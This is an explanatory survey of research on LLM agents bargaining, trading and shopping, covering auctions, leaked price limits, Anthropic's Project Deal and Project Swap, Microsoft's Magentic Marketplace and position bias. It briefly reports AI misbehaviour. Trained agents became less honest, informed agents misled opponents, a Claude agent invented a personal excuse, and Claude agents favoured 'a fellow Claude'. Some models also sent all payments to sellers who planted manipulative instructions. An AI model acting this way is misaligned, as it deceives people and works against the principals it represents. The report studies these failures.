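The auction had three buyers and three sellers, each trading at most one unit. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, without seeing the others' prices or talking to them. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint between the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

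Full information lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models and raised it only for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The total fell from 94.6% of the possible gain to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 93.6% to 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The agents still paired up almost perfectly. If every pair with something to gain had traded, the total gains would have exceeded 99% of the maximum for all ten models. But some pairs missed trades because their prices didn't meet. Suppose a buyer values the good at 90 and a seller's cost is 40. If each can see the whole gap of 50, the seller may ask 80 and the buyer bid 50, and the trade fails. If they know only the rankings, neither can tell how large the gap is, and both make offers closer to their own limits. With exact information, sellers asked for more above their costs in every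 model, and buyers bid further below their valuations in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The losses were concentrated in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide gap between cost and valuation.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, good deals fail because the two sides' limits are hidden. Revealing everything removes that obstacle, but each side still wants most of the gain that both can now see. Any price between 40 and 90 would work if both named it, but a single sealed round doesn't help them pick the same one. With exact information, GPT-5.1 agents that could talk agreed more often, but in the auction the same model's share of the possible gain fell from 98.9% to 91.0%.

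The researchers ran every model at low reasoning effort. An agent that reasons for longer might hold back because it expects the other side to push its price too, or it might push harder.

### When the two models differ

The main tests were repeated with all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In two-good swaps, GPT-5.1 and Gemini lost 9.6 percentage points with exact values when one side had more opportunity to extract. Sonnet and Grok gained between 10.8 and 23.8 points, depending on the market. Both results resemble those the models got against copies of themselves.

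In single-good sales with a small surplus, every pairing did better with exact information, since the agents could find the narrow range of prices that suited both. When the surplus was large, the three pairings with GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower with exact information. In the auction, all six pairings scored between 4.9 and 14.6 points lower with it, including those with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had gained when it played only against itself.

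These figures average over both ways of assigning the two models to the roles. They measure how well a pair did together but not which model got the better deal, so the experiment doesn't show whether one provider's agents profit from exact information at the expense of another's.

### When only one side knows

In theory, an agent that knows the other side's limit should do better than one that doesn't. The auctions in *Who Should Know What?* support this. The sellers' share of the realized gains rose when only the sellers had exact figures and fell when only the buyers had them. In one-to-one sales with two messages, exact information helped sellers who made the offer. For nine of the ten models, it either made no difference or did harm when sellers could only respond to an offer.

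*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite, with the better-informed side getting less of the surplus. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba each bargained against copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time, under Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both sides' price limits, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them. When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly.

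The researchers' explanation is that the uninformed side opens with an ambitious price because it doesn't know the other side's limit, and the informed side concedes towards that price. For example, a buyer who thinks the seller's cost could be very low starts with a very low bid. The seller knows a deal is possible and lowers its price to reach one. Informed agents also misled the other side about their limits, according to a language model that judged the transcripts, but this didn't win them a larger share.

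The two studies may disagree because they differ in who can make a final offer. Knowing the other side's limit is most useful to an agent that can name a price just inside it when the other side can't make a counteroffer. In the grocery game, neither side could do this until the last round, and even then both named prices at once. This probably isn't the full explanation, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary trials with alternating offers.

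Models can learn through training to use what they know about the other side. The same researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to its share of the surplus. Against an untrained seller, a trained buyer that knew both sides' price limits pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus. One trained seller got an average price above what the good was worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money. The trained agents also became less honest, although lying was not part of the reward. A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals than before training.

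### The cost of revealing a limit

An agent has to know its principal's reservation price to decide when to walk away, and it can easily reveal that price by accident. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measures how often this happens and how much the principal could lose. The agents negotiate over refunds, bills, deposits and private sales against a scripted opponent. Surplus is measured on a scale from 0, for a deal exactly at the principal's reservation price, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could get.

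A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu changed only one thing, adding a sentence that stated the agent's limit, the average fell to 0.00. If the bicycle's owner wrote "I can't go below 60", the scripted opponent would offer 60 and stay there. The fall to zero is therefore built into the opponent's script, and it shows the worst case rather than what an ordinary buyer would do.

Liu also added such a sentence to the first message of two small language models. In negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and where the agent hadn't already revealed the limit on its own, surplus fell by 0.30 with one model and 0.32 with the other. Across all the scenarios where a deal was possible, the share that ended in one fell by 18 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

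Many models revealed the limit without any help. Across 17 models with downloadable weights, this happened in between 2% of negotiations, for one version of Google's Gemma 4, and 80%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. Sometimes the agent revealed the limit in an apparent attempt to be firm. In one dispute over an internet bill, it asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint if the company didn't offer at least $145, and the company offered $145. Nearly all the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it, so a user who checks only that the agent stayed within its instructions would miss this problem. The tests didn't include the leading commercial models, which may reveal the limit less often.

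How much an agent loses by revealing its limit depends on the agent it is bargaining with. The grocery agents that knew each other's limits mostly split the surplus evenly, and Liu notes that the scripted opponent is harsher than today's language models. But in the simulated shop, sellers raised their prices after buyers revealed their budgets, and the trained Qwen buyer shows how quickly a model can become better at this. A person who can't tell what kind of agent is on the other side has good reason to keep their limit out of the conversation, or to use an agent that can't send it.

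### The same rule and different estimates

Agents often can only estimate what a good is worth to their own side, though the agents discussed so far have known it exactly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each use different data to estimate what a good is worth to the buyer.

Suppose both principals believe the buyer should keep at least 20% of what the bicycle is worth to the buyer. The seller's agent thinks it is worth 110 to the buyer and asks for 80% of that, or 88. The buyer's agent puts the value at 100 and won't pay more than 80. They don't trade, even though both agents follow the same rule and the owner would have accepted anything above 60.

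In general, if the seller's agent leaves the buyer a share η of its estimate and the buyer's agent insists on a share σ of its own, they can trade only if

(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate

If the seller leaves the buyer exactly the share the buyer asks for, trade fails whenever the seller's estimate of the value is higher than the buyer's. When each estimate is equally likely to be the higher one, the agents lose half of the possible sales. If the seller leaves the buyer 30% and the buyer asks for only 20%, the sale still goes through when the seller's estimate is up to about 14% above the buyer's. In the bicycle example, this seller would ask for 77 and the buyer's agent would accept.

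Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule wouldn't save the sale at 88, because the agents disagree about the bicycle's value. Evidence for the estimate of 110 might save it, if the buyer's agent raised its own estimate in response. A price guide that both agents trust could also bring their estimates closer.

Proof of the rule can also help when a buyer can't otherwise check how a seller sets its prices. Such a buyer may protect itself with a strict demand, which blocks some good trades. In one of Xie's numerical examples, once the seller can prove that its agent follows a restrained pricing rule, the buyer lowers the share it insists on from 25% to 5%, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they don't indicate how often it would. The basic model also gives each agent a fixed rule and the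 seller a single offer, whereas two LLM agents stuck at 88 and 80 could keep talking and perhaps settle at 84.

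## Two office markets where agents traded real goods

In most experiments so far, agents traded goods that didn't exist, so researchers could set every valuation and measure the surplus exactly. But nobody had to give up what the agents sold or keep what they bought. Anthropic ran two markets in which Claude agents traded its employees' belongings. Nobody knows exactly what a used snowboard is worth to its next owner, so researchers can't calculate each side's share of the surplus in these markets. They can still test whether a stronger model gets a better price for the same object, and ask people what they think of the deals their agents make.

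### How Project Deal worked

In December 2025, 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office took part in a week-long classifieds market, which the company described in April 2026. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent, so a bad purchase cost the volunteer real money.

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The market ran on the office's Slack, where a program picked agents in random order to post a listing, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language and couldn't consult their users.

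Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run's deals would be carried out, and participants didn't know which run it was or that the models differed. It was an all-Opus run, so no goods changed hands on terms that a Haiku agent had accepted.

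In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One participant had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. In an all-Opus market, this agent advertised for any kind of bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The cowboy agent pointed to the worn tires and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Revealing the budget did no obvious harm, since the seller asked for well under $100 and then lowered its price. In another run, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

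The short interviews left large gaps in what the agents knew about their users. One agent judged its user's taste in snowboards correctly but didn't know he already owned one, so it bought him an identical board.

### What the stronger model gained

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates of how Opus agents compared with Haiku agents.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
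| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Comparing the average number of deals for each model could mislead, because some people brought more popular goods than others. Suppose Ann's popular goods lead to nine deals if her agent uses Opus and seven if it uses Haiku, while Bob's goods lead to three and one. If Ann gets Haiku and Bob gets Opus, Haiku looks better by seven deals to three. To avoid this, Anthropic's estimate of completed deals includes person fixed effects, which in practice means comparing each person with themselves across the two mixed runs. In the example, this comparison would show that Ann and Bob each make two more deals with Opus. Only people whose model changed between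 those runs provide information about the difference, and with random assignment that should be about half of the 69.

Across all four runs, people averaged about 5.7 deals each per run, so two more is a large difference. Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. Participants listed about eight items each, so a 6.6-point higher chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale, which would leave about one and a half purchases. An extra purchase helps only if the person wants the item more than the money, which isn't guaranteed, as the duplicate snowboard shows.

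The difference in sale rates just misses statistical significance. The data fit anything from no difference to an advantage of about 13 points for Opus, so a real effect is quite possible.

The figure of two extra deals also depends on who else is trading. If an Opus agent buys the folding bike, a Haiku agent can't, so some of the Opus users' extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users. If everyone had upgraded to Opus, they probably wouldn't all have made two more deals. The four runs produced 782 deals, and the three that didn't count averaged about 199 each, slightly more than the all-Opus run that did, so there is no sign that Haiku agents made a market less active.

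Prices can only be compared between sales of the same item, since an agent that sells a bike for $40 hasn't necessarily bargained better than one that sells a book for $10. In the two mixed runs, 44 items sold both times, once by each model, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The estimates in the table use all 782 deals and also account for the buyer's model. The all-Opus runs can't compare the two models, but their prices help establish what each item usually sells for.

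The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so an advantage of $2.68 is 22% of the median price or 13% of the average. The 13% figure is probably the better guide, because expensive items can dominate an average measured in dollars. The $27 gap on the folding bike counts as much as a $2.70 gap on each of ten cheap items. Someone who made three sales and three purchases at the estimated advantages would be about $15 better off with Opus.

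Part of a seller's advantage can come from the opening price. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked the price down to $35.

Only completed sales have prices, which weakens the price estimates even with random assignment. If Opus agents were better at finding the buyer who most wanted an item, part of their advantage came from searching rather than bargaining. Anthropic acknowledges that this might make the effect look too large. The user gets the same money either way, but a developer trying to improve a weak agent would want to know which skill it lacks.

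Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. For the same item, replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer raises the price by an estimated $2.45, less than half of the $5.55 gap between those averages. Much of the rest could reflect differences in the items each pairing traded.

### Asking an agent to be tough

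Some participants wanted their agents to be nice, since the other traders were colleagues. Others wanted them to be aggressive, including one who asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared those participants' results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the prices buyers paid. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

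That conclusion is less secure than the finding about models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who ask for a tough agent may also own different things or want different prices. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. Aggressive instructions changed the chance of a sale by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus. But the margin of error was about plus or minus 13 points. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but that estimate is so rough that they could have paid $3 less, a larger saving than buyers got from being represented by Opus. So the experiment didn't detect an effect of tough instructions, but it could easily have missed one of a useful size.

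### Did people notice the worse deals?

The Decoder reported the experiment under a headline that ends "the losers don't even notice". Anthropic wrote, slightly more cautiously, that people with weaker agents "might not realize they're worse off". The evidence comes from a survey that participants took before they learned which run was real.

People rated how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, both near the middle of the scale. But deals that are unfair in opposite directions can also average about 4. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", a strong agent that sold high and bought low would get ratings on both sides of 4, which would cancel out. If the ends instead meant "unfair to me" and "unfair to the other person", the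 matching averages would be better evidence that people saw no difference in fairness between the two models' deals.

People also rated their satisfaction with each deal on a seven-point scale. Opus deals scored 0.22 points higher, with a margin of error of about half a point. The survey therefore rules out a large difference in satisfaction but not a moderate one.

In the most direct test, people ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them ranked the Opus run higher, and 11 the Haiku run. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

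But a sample of 28 can detect only a strong preference. At least 20 people would have had to choose the same model for the result to be significant. If 61% of all such users preferred their Opus results, as in this sample, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. A reliable test would need about 170 people. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42%, which would mean people slightly preferred the weaker agent's results, to 76%, which would mean about three quarters of them recognized the better ones.

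Even a perfectly observant person might rank the Haiku run first. The rankings covered everything an agent had bought and sold, and getting the one lamp someone really wanted could outweigh $15 in better prices. A Haiku user who sold a bike for $38 may have been glad to be rid of it. They gained less than they could have, but may have been no worse off than if they had kept the bike, so someone could reasonably call both $38 and $65 fair.

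Participants could also see how all four runs had turned out, whereas someone who uses an agent on a real marketplace sees one price and never learns what a better agent would have got. If people rarely notice a gap of a few dollars when the results are side by side, they should notice it even less often without a comparison. Anthropic's survey makes this plausible but is too small to establish it. A more direct test would tell people that some of them had a weaker agent and ask them to guess whether they did.

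### Books without prices

The snowboard was a problem of information, and Anthropic measured such problems directly in its next market, Project Swap, published in September 2026. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and Claude talked with each person for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled over and swapped the books on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* reports 201 participants, nearly three times as many as in Project Deal.

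Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with their agent's ranking of the same books. The agents put the same book first in 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent that guessed would get 22 or 23 right on average, and these agents got about 27. In the other 39% of pairs, the agents still preferred the book their user liked less. The measure treats all mistakes alike, though mixing up a person's fifth and sixth choices does much less harm than mixing up their first and tenth.

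Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their users. Suppose Ann has a novel and would prefer Bob's history book, while Bob would prefer the novel. If Ann's agent has her preference wrong, it will turn down the swap, and both people will keep the book they like less. A better negotiator with the same wrong information would also turn it down, but one more question in the interview might have prevented the mistake.

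In *Mind or Message?*, by contrast, the agents started with precise preferences and still wasted about a fifth of the joint value. The book market was probably easier to trade in, because an agent with a single book mostly has to decide whether it prefers another, while a deal over several issues can go wrong in many more ways. Good trading in Project Swap is therefore weak evidence that agents would do equally well with a complicated contract.

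### Ruthless and cooperative agents

Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This removes two weaknesses of Project Deal, which had only two mixed runs and let people choose their own instructions. Repeating the same market many times makes a lucky early swap matter much less.

Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to make sure that everyone got a book. According to Clubic, the cooperative agents were twice as likely as the ruthless ones to accept a book that their own user ranked lower. Yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale that, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, runs from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku to Opus raised the score by 0.12, six times as much.

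Barter may explain part of this small gap. In a sale, a tough agent can push the price up dollar by dollar. When each side has one book and no money, the agent can only hold out for a different book. Ruthlessness could help more in a market with cash, although Project Deal didn't detect much of an effect there either.

Accepting a worse book can also help an agent get a better one later. Suppose Ann wants Bob's book, Bob wants Carla's and Carla wants Ann's. No direct swap gives both sides the book they want. But Ann can swap with Carla, taking a book she likes less, and then trade that book for Bob's, so that all three get their first choice. An agent that refuses every book its user likes less would block the first trade. Cooperative agents may have recovered some of what they gave up by starting more of these chains, but the small gap doesn't show whether they did.

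The scores also measure people's happiness with their books only indirectly. According to Clubic, they came from Claude's ranking of the books, which matched people's own rankings only moderately well. An Opus agent that scored higher was better at getting what it believed its user wanted. By a rough calculation, if agents agree with their users on 61% of pairs, a book three places higher in the agent's ranking is only about one place higher in the user's own. The 0.12 gained from a better model might then be about 0.04 for the user. The 0.02 from ruthlessness would shrink in the same proportion, so the model would still matter more than the instructions.

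Imas and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their car experiment, where prompts mattered more than models. The two findings are easier to reconcile if a prompt's content matters more than the attitude it tells the agent to take. People in the car experiment wrote whole strategies, while Anthropic compared a tough approach with a friendly one, and an instruction to be ruthless contains no information about which book the user would like.

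The Project Swap report compares AI agents to people who trade for others, Realtid writes. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The ranking of ten books is a small version of such a test. It would detect an agent that bargains well for the wrong thing, which a test of negotiating skill alone would miss.

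### Colleagues, copies and small stakes

Both markets took place inside Anthropic, the company that makes the agents. Participants in Project Deal had volunteered, and Anthropic says they may be unusually willing to let AI run part of their lives, so the 46% who said they would pay for such a service are a poor guide to public demand. The price gap between Opus and Haiku depends less on who took part, because it is measured on the same items. But colleagues who will see each other again may set gentler limits than strangers would.

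Every agent was also a version of Claude, so neither experiment shows how Claude would do against another company's model. Liang and Xu found that a model's results can change greatly depending on which company made the model on the other side. Agents from one family may also be unusually friendly to one another. One participant told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for the ping-pong balls. The seller's agent was delighted that they would go to "a fellow Claude", and the sale went through, though a rival company's agent might have asked for $5.

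Some agents also made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologized for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The dog outing went ahead and nobody was harmed, but an invented detail about the condition of a car could cost a buyer thousands of dollars.

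Participants also had little reason to cheat. Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive, and a typical item cost $12. The gap between strong and weak models could be wider in a market with dishonest traders, since a seller might trick a weak agent into revealing its limit, as some entrants did to other agents in the MIT competition. The gap could be narrower for ordinary goods with well-known prices, because even a weak agent can look up what a new paperback costs. Anthropic has been asking law firms how wary an agent should be of the AI on the other side and when it should check with its user mid-negotiation, according to Financial Times reporting summarized by Clubic. If the agent in Project Deal had been able to check with its user, it might have found out about the first snowboard.

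## Finding and choosing among many sellers

In Project Deal, Anthropic's stronger agents may have got better prices partly because they found the right buyers. Searching is a large part of trading in an open market. Before an agent can bargain over a bicycle, it has to find sellers, decide how many to contact, compare their offers and decide when to stop looking. Even an agent that bargains very well can get a poor deal if it contacts the wrong sellers.

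### When to stop looking

Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at 100, and sellers' prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100. The buyer's agent learns a price only by asking, and each inquiry costs 5 in time and fees. If the best price so far is 90, one more inquiry saves 11.25 on average, so it's worth making. At 80, the average saving is exactly 5, so the agent should accept any price of 80 or less. On average, it then makes two inquiries and pays 70. If an inquiry costs only 0.2, the agent should hold out for 64 or less, which takes ten inquiries on average and lowers the average price to 62. The main reason to expect shopping agents to help buyers is that they make inquiries cheap.

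Sellers usually differ in ways the agent can see before it asks. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman solved this more general problem with a method that *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) describes as Pandora's rule. Each unexamined option has a reservation value, the guaranteed gain that would be just as good as the chance to examine that option. For the bicycle sellers, this value is 20 when an inquiry costs 5. The searcher always examines the option with the highest reservation value next, and stops when the best gain found so far exceeds every remaining reservation value.

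*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to markets where buyers know the prices but have to check whether a seller meets their needs. If one check is enough to find out, a seller's score is the value of a suitable seller to the buyer, minus the price, minus the cost of the check divided by the chance of passing it. Suppose a suitable caterer is worth 100 to the buyer and a check costs 2. A caterer who charges 75 but has only a 20% chance of being suitable scores 100 − 75 − 10 = 15. One who charges 80 and has an 80% chance scores 17.5, so the agent should check the more expensive caterer first. If that caterer passes, the agent should book immediately.

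Taking the first adequate offer can be the best policy if the agent chooses the order in which it asks sellers, but it works badly when the sellers' reply speed sets that order. Suppose three sellers offer identical bicycles that cost them 60 each. One replies within a second and asks 95, another asks 75 after ten seconds, and the last asks 70 after a minute. If the principal values the bicycle at 100 and the agent accepts any price below that, the agent pays 95 and the principal gains 5 instead of 30. The slowest seller could win the sale at 95 by replying first, but not by cutting its price to 65.

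### A simulated restaurant market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study trade from search to payment. Each customer has an agent with a request, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. Each business's agent has access to the menu and amenities but not the customer's budget. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran one market for Mexican restaurants and another for home contractors, both with invented data.

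They scored each purchase from the customer's side:

customer's gain = value of the need × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides every item and amenity on the list, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable meal is worth $22, and a customer who pays $10 gains $12. The same customer loses $10 at a restaurant without outdoor seating. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers. Real diners would get something from a good meal without live music, so the formula overstates the harm of many mistakes.

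Under ideal search, the agent started with the three best matches for its request. Under realistic search, it had to write its own query and page through lists of ten businesses, which the directory matched to the query by menu items. The researchers compared the agents with simple rules, such as choosing the cheapest business that had the right dishes.

With realistic search, agents built on the leading commercial models beat that rule because they could ask about amenities. With ideal search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b beat its commercial GPT-4o in the restaurant market, but the open models generally did much worse when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14b did badly with both kinds of search, sometimes stopping before paying or buying far more than its customer needed.

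### Longer lists, worse meals

The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement gives these approximate totals for restaurant customers, out of a maximum of about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
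| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The announcement's text puts GPT-5's final figure at 1,400, but its chart and the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report both point to about 1,100.)

The longer lists didn't offer much more real choice, although the researchers call this finding a paradox of choice. They had built three businesses around each customer's order and made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's, so most of the other results were useless to that customer. GPT-5 did nearly as well as possible with three results, so the top three must usually have included a suitable restaurant. A perfect agent would have ignored the rest and lost nothing. In a market where longer lists contain better bargains, welfare might rise with the number of results.

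The models went wrong in different ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash sent more than a hundred messages per customer, while Claude Sonnet 4 contacted few businesses, often ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted. GPT-4.1 also contacted few businesses but chose them well. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's context and introduce poor proposals early. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its performance may have fallen more than it would have with full reasoning.

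### The first proposal wins

These agents usually accepted the first proposal they received, so a poor proposal that arrived early could do harm. The table gives Microsoft's figures for how often each model chose the first, second or third proposal to arrive.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
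| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of replying first as 10- to 30-fold, but the smallest they found was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Their percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each set probably comes from about 15 purchases. Moving one purchase from the first proposal to the third would cut a 14-fold advantage to 6.5-fold. The bias is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

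It's also unclear how much customers lost when agents took the first proposal. In a companion test of list order, the researchers used three identical businesses. If the three proposals in the speed test were just as similar, customers lost nothing. The speed test would then show that agents choose the earliest of equal offers, but not how much cheaper a later offer must be to win. Bansal and colleagues infer that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices. That follows if agents pay before the other proposals arrive, but the experiment didn't let businesses invest in faster replies or better offers.

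If the inference is right, sellers with fast automated agents have an advantage over slower sellers, such as restaurants whose owners approve offers by hand. A marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline, as a sealed-bid auction does.

Sellers in the simulation could also try to manipulate the customers' agents with false claims or planted instructions. Some models hardly changed their choices, while others sent every payment to the manipulative seller under certain attacks.

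### Does the bias persist in 2026?

Nobody appears to have repeated the proposal test on models released in 2026. Several studies from this year test a related habit, a preference for whatever comes first in a list, but a model can have one habit without the other. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash all strongly favored the first proposal, yet in the companion test they chose almost evenly among the three listed businesses. The tests differ in that an agent can see a whole list at once but has to wait for a late proposal.

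In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels in thousands of paired comparisons, then swapped the order and asked again. Five small open models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, chose the hotel listed first at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to what the hotels offered, though some still leaned towards one position.

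*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much money the first position is worth, which the proposal test does not. When two products had the same price, every model nearly always picked the first. But for the models that paid attention to price, a discount of at most 3.2% on the other product cancelled this advantage, which is about 2.50 on a bicycle priced at 80. For Llama-3.1-8B and Amazon's Nova Micro, which mostly ignored price, the first position was worth more than 80% of the price. An agent that picks the first option nearly 100% of the time may therefore have only a weak tie-breaking habit, or it may hardly compare the options at all.

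Reasoning seems to make agents less biased by list order. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing less than it did for people. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. A 2026 agent with time to reason is therefore probably less biased by list order than Microsoft's 2025 results might suggest, but it could still accept the first adequate proposal unless it is told to wait.

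### What agents pick from a shop page

On an ordinary shopping site, the agent reads a page of products and chooses one instead of waiting for proposals. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each. In every version, a program randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so the researchers could measure how each one affected the agent's choice.

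They modelled each product's appeal, U, as a sum of effects, and its chance of being chosen as exp(U) divided by the total of exp(U) over all eight products. The table applies their estimates to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the price cut follow from their estimated price effects.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
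|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. An unbiased agent choosing among eight identical products would pick each position 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would pick the top left corner an estimated 37% of the time, Gemini 13% and Claude 11%. Claude favored the middle of the top row. Moving a product there from the bottom right corner would raise its share of Claude's purchases from 4.5% to about 27%. A shop that sells the top left corner as its best spot would therefore be offering sellers little of value when the shopper is Claude.

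With Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, far more than the 3.2% in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. The studies used different models, and the choices also differed in difficulty. The better deal is obvious when two products differ only in price, but position can matter more among eight products with different features, ratings and badges.

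Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more price-sensitive and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained. The bias also remained when the agents saw a plain text list instead of a web page. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products that hadn't changed.

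A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports effects in the same directions, and position effects still vary by model, but it doesn't give effect sizes. The general pattern has therefore held for a newer generation of models, though the exact percentages above probably haven't.

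### Sellers write for the agent

Allouah and colleagues also tested how a seller might respond. They gave a second model one product's details and the sales shares of its competitors, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. They then reran the same 200 shopping trips. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

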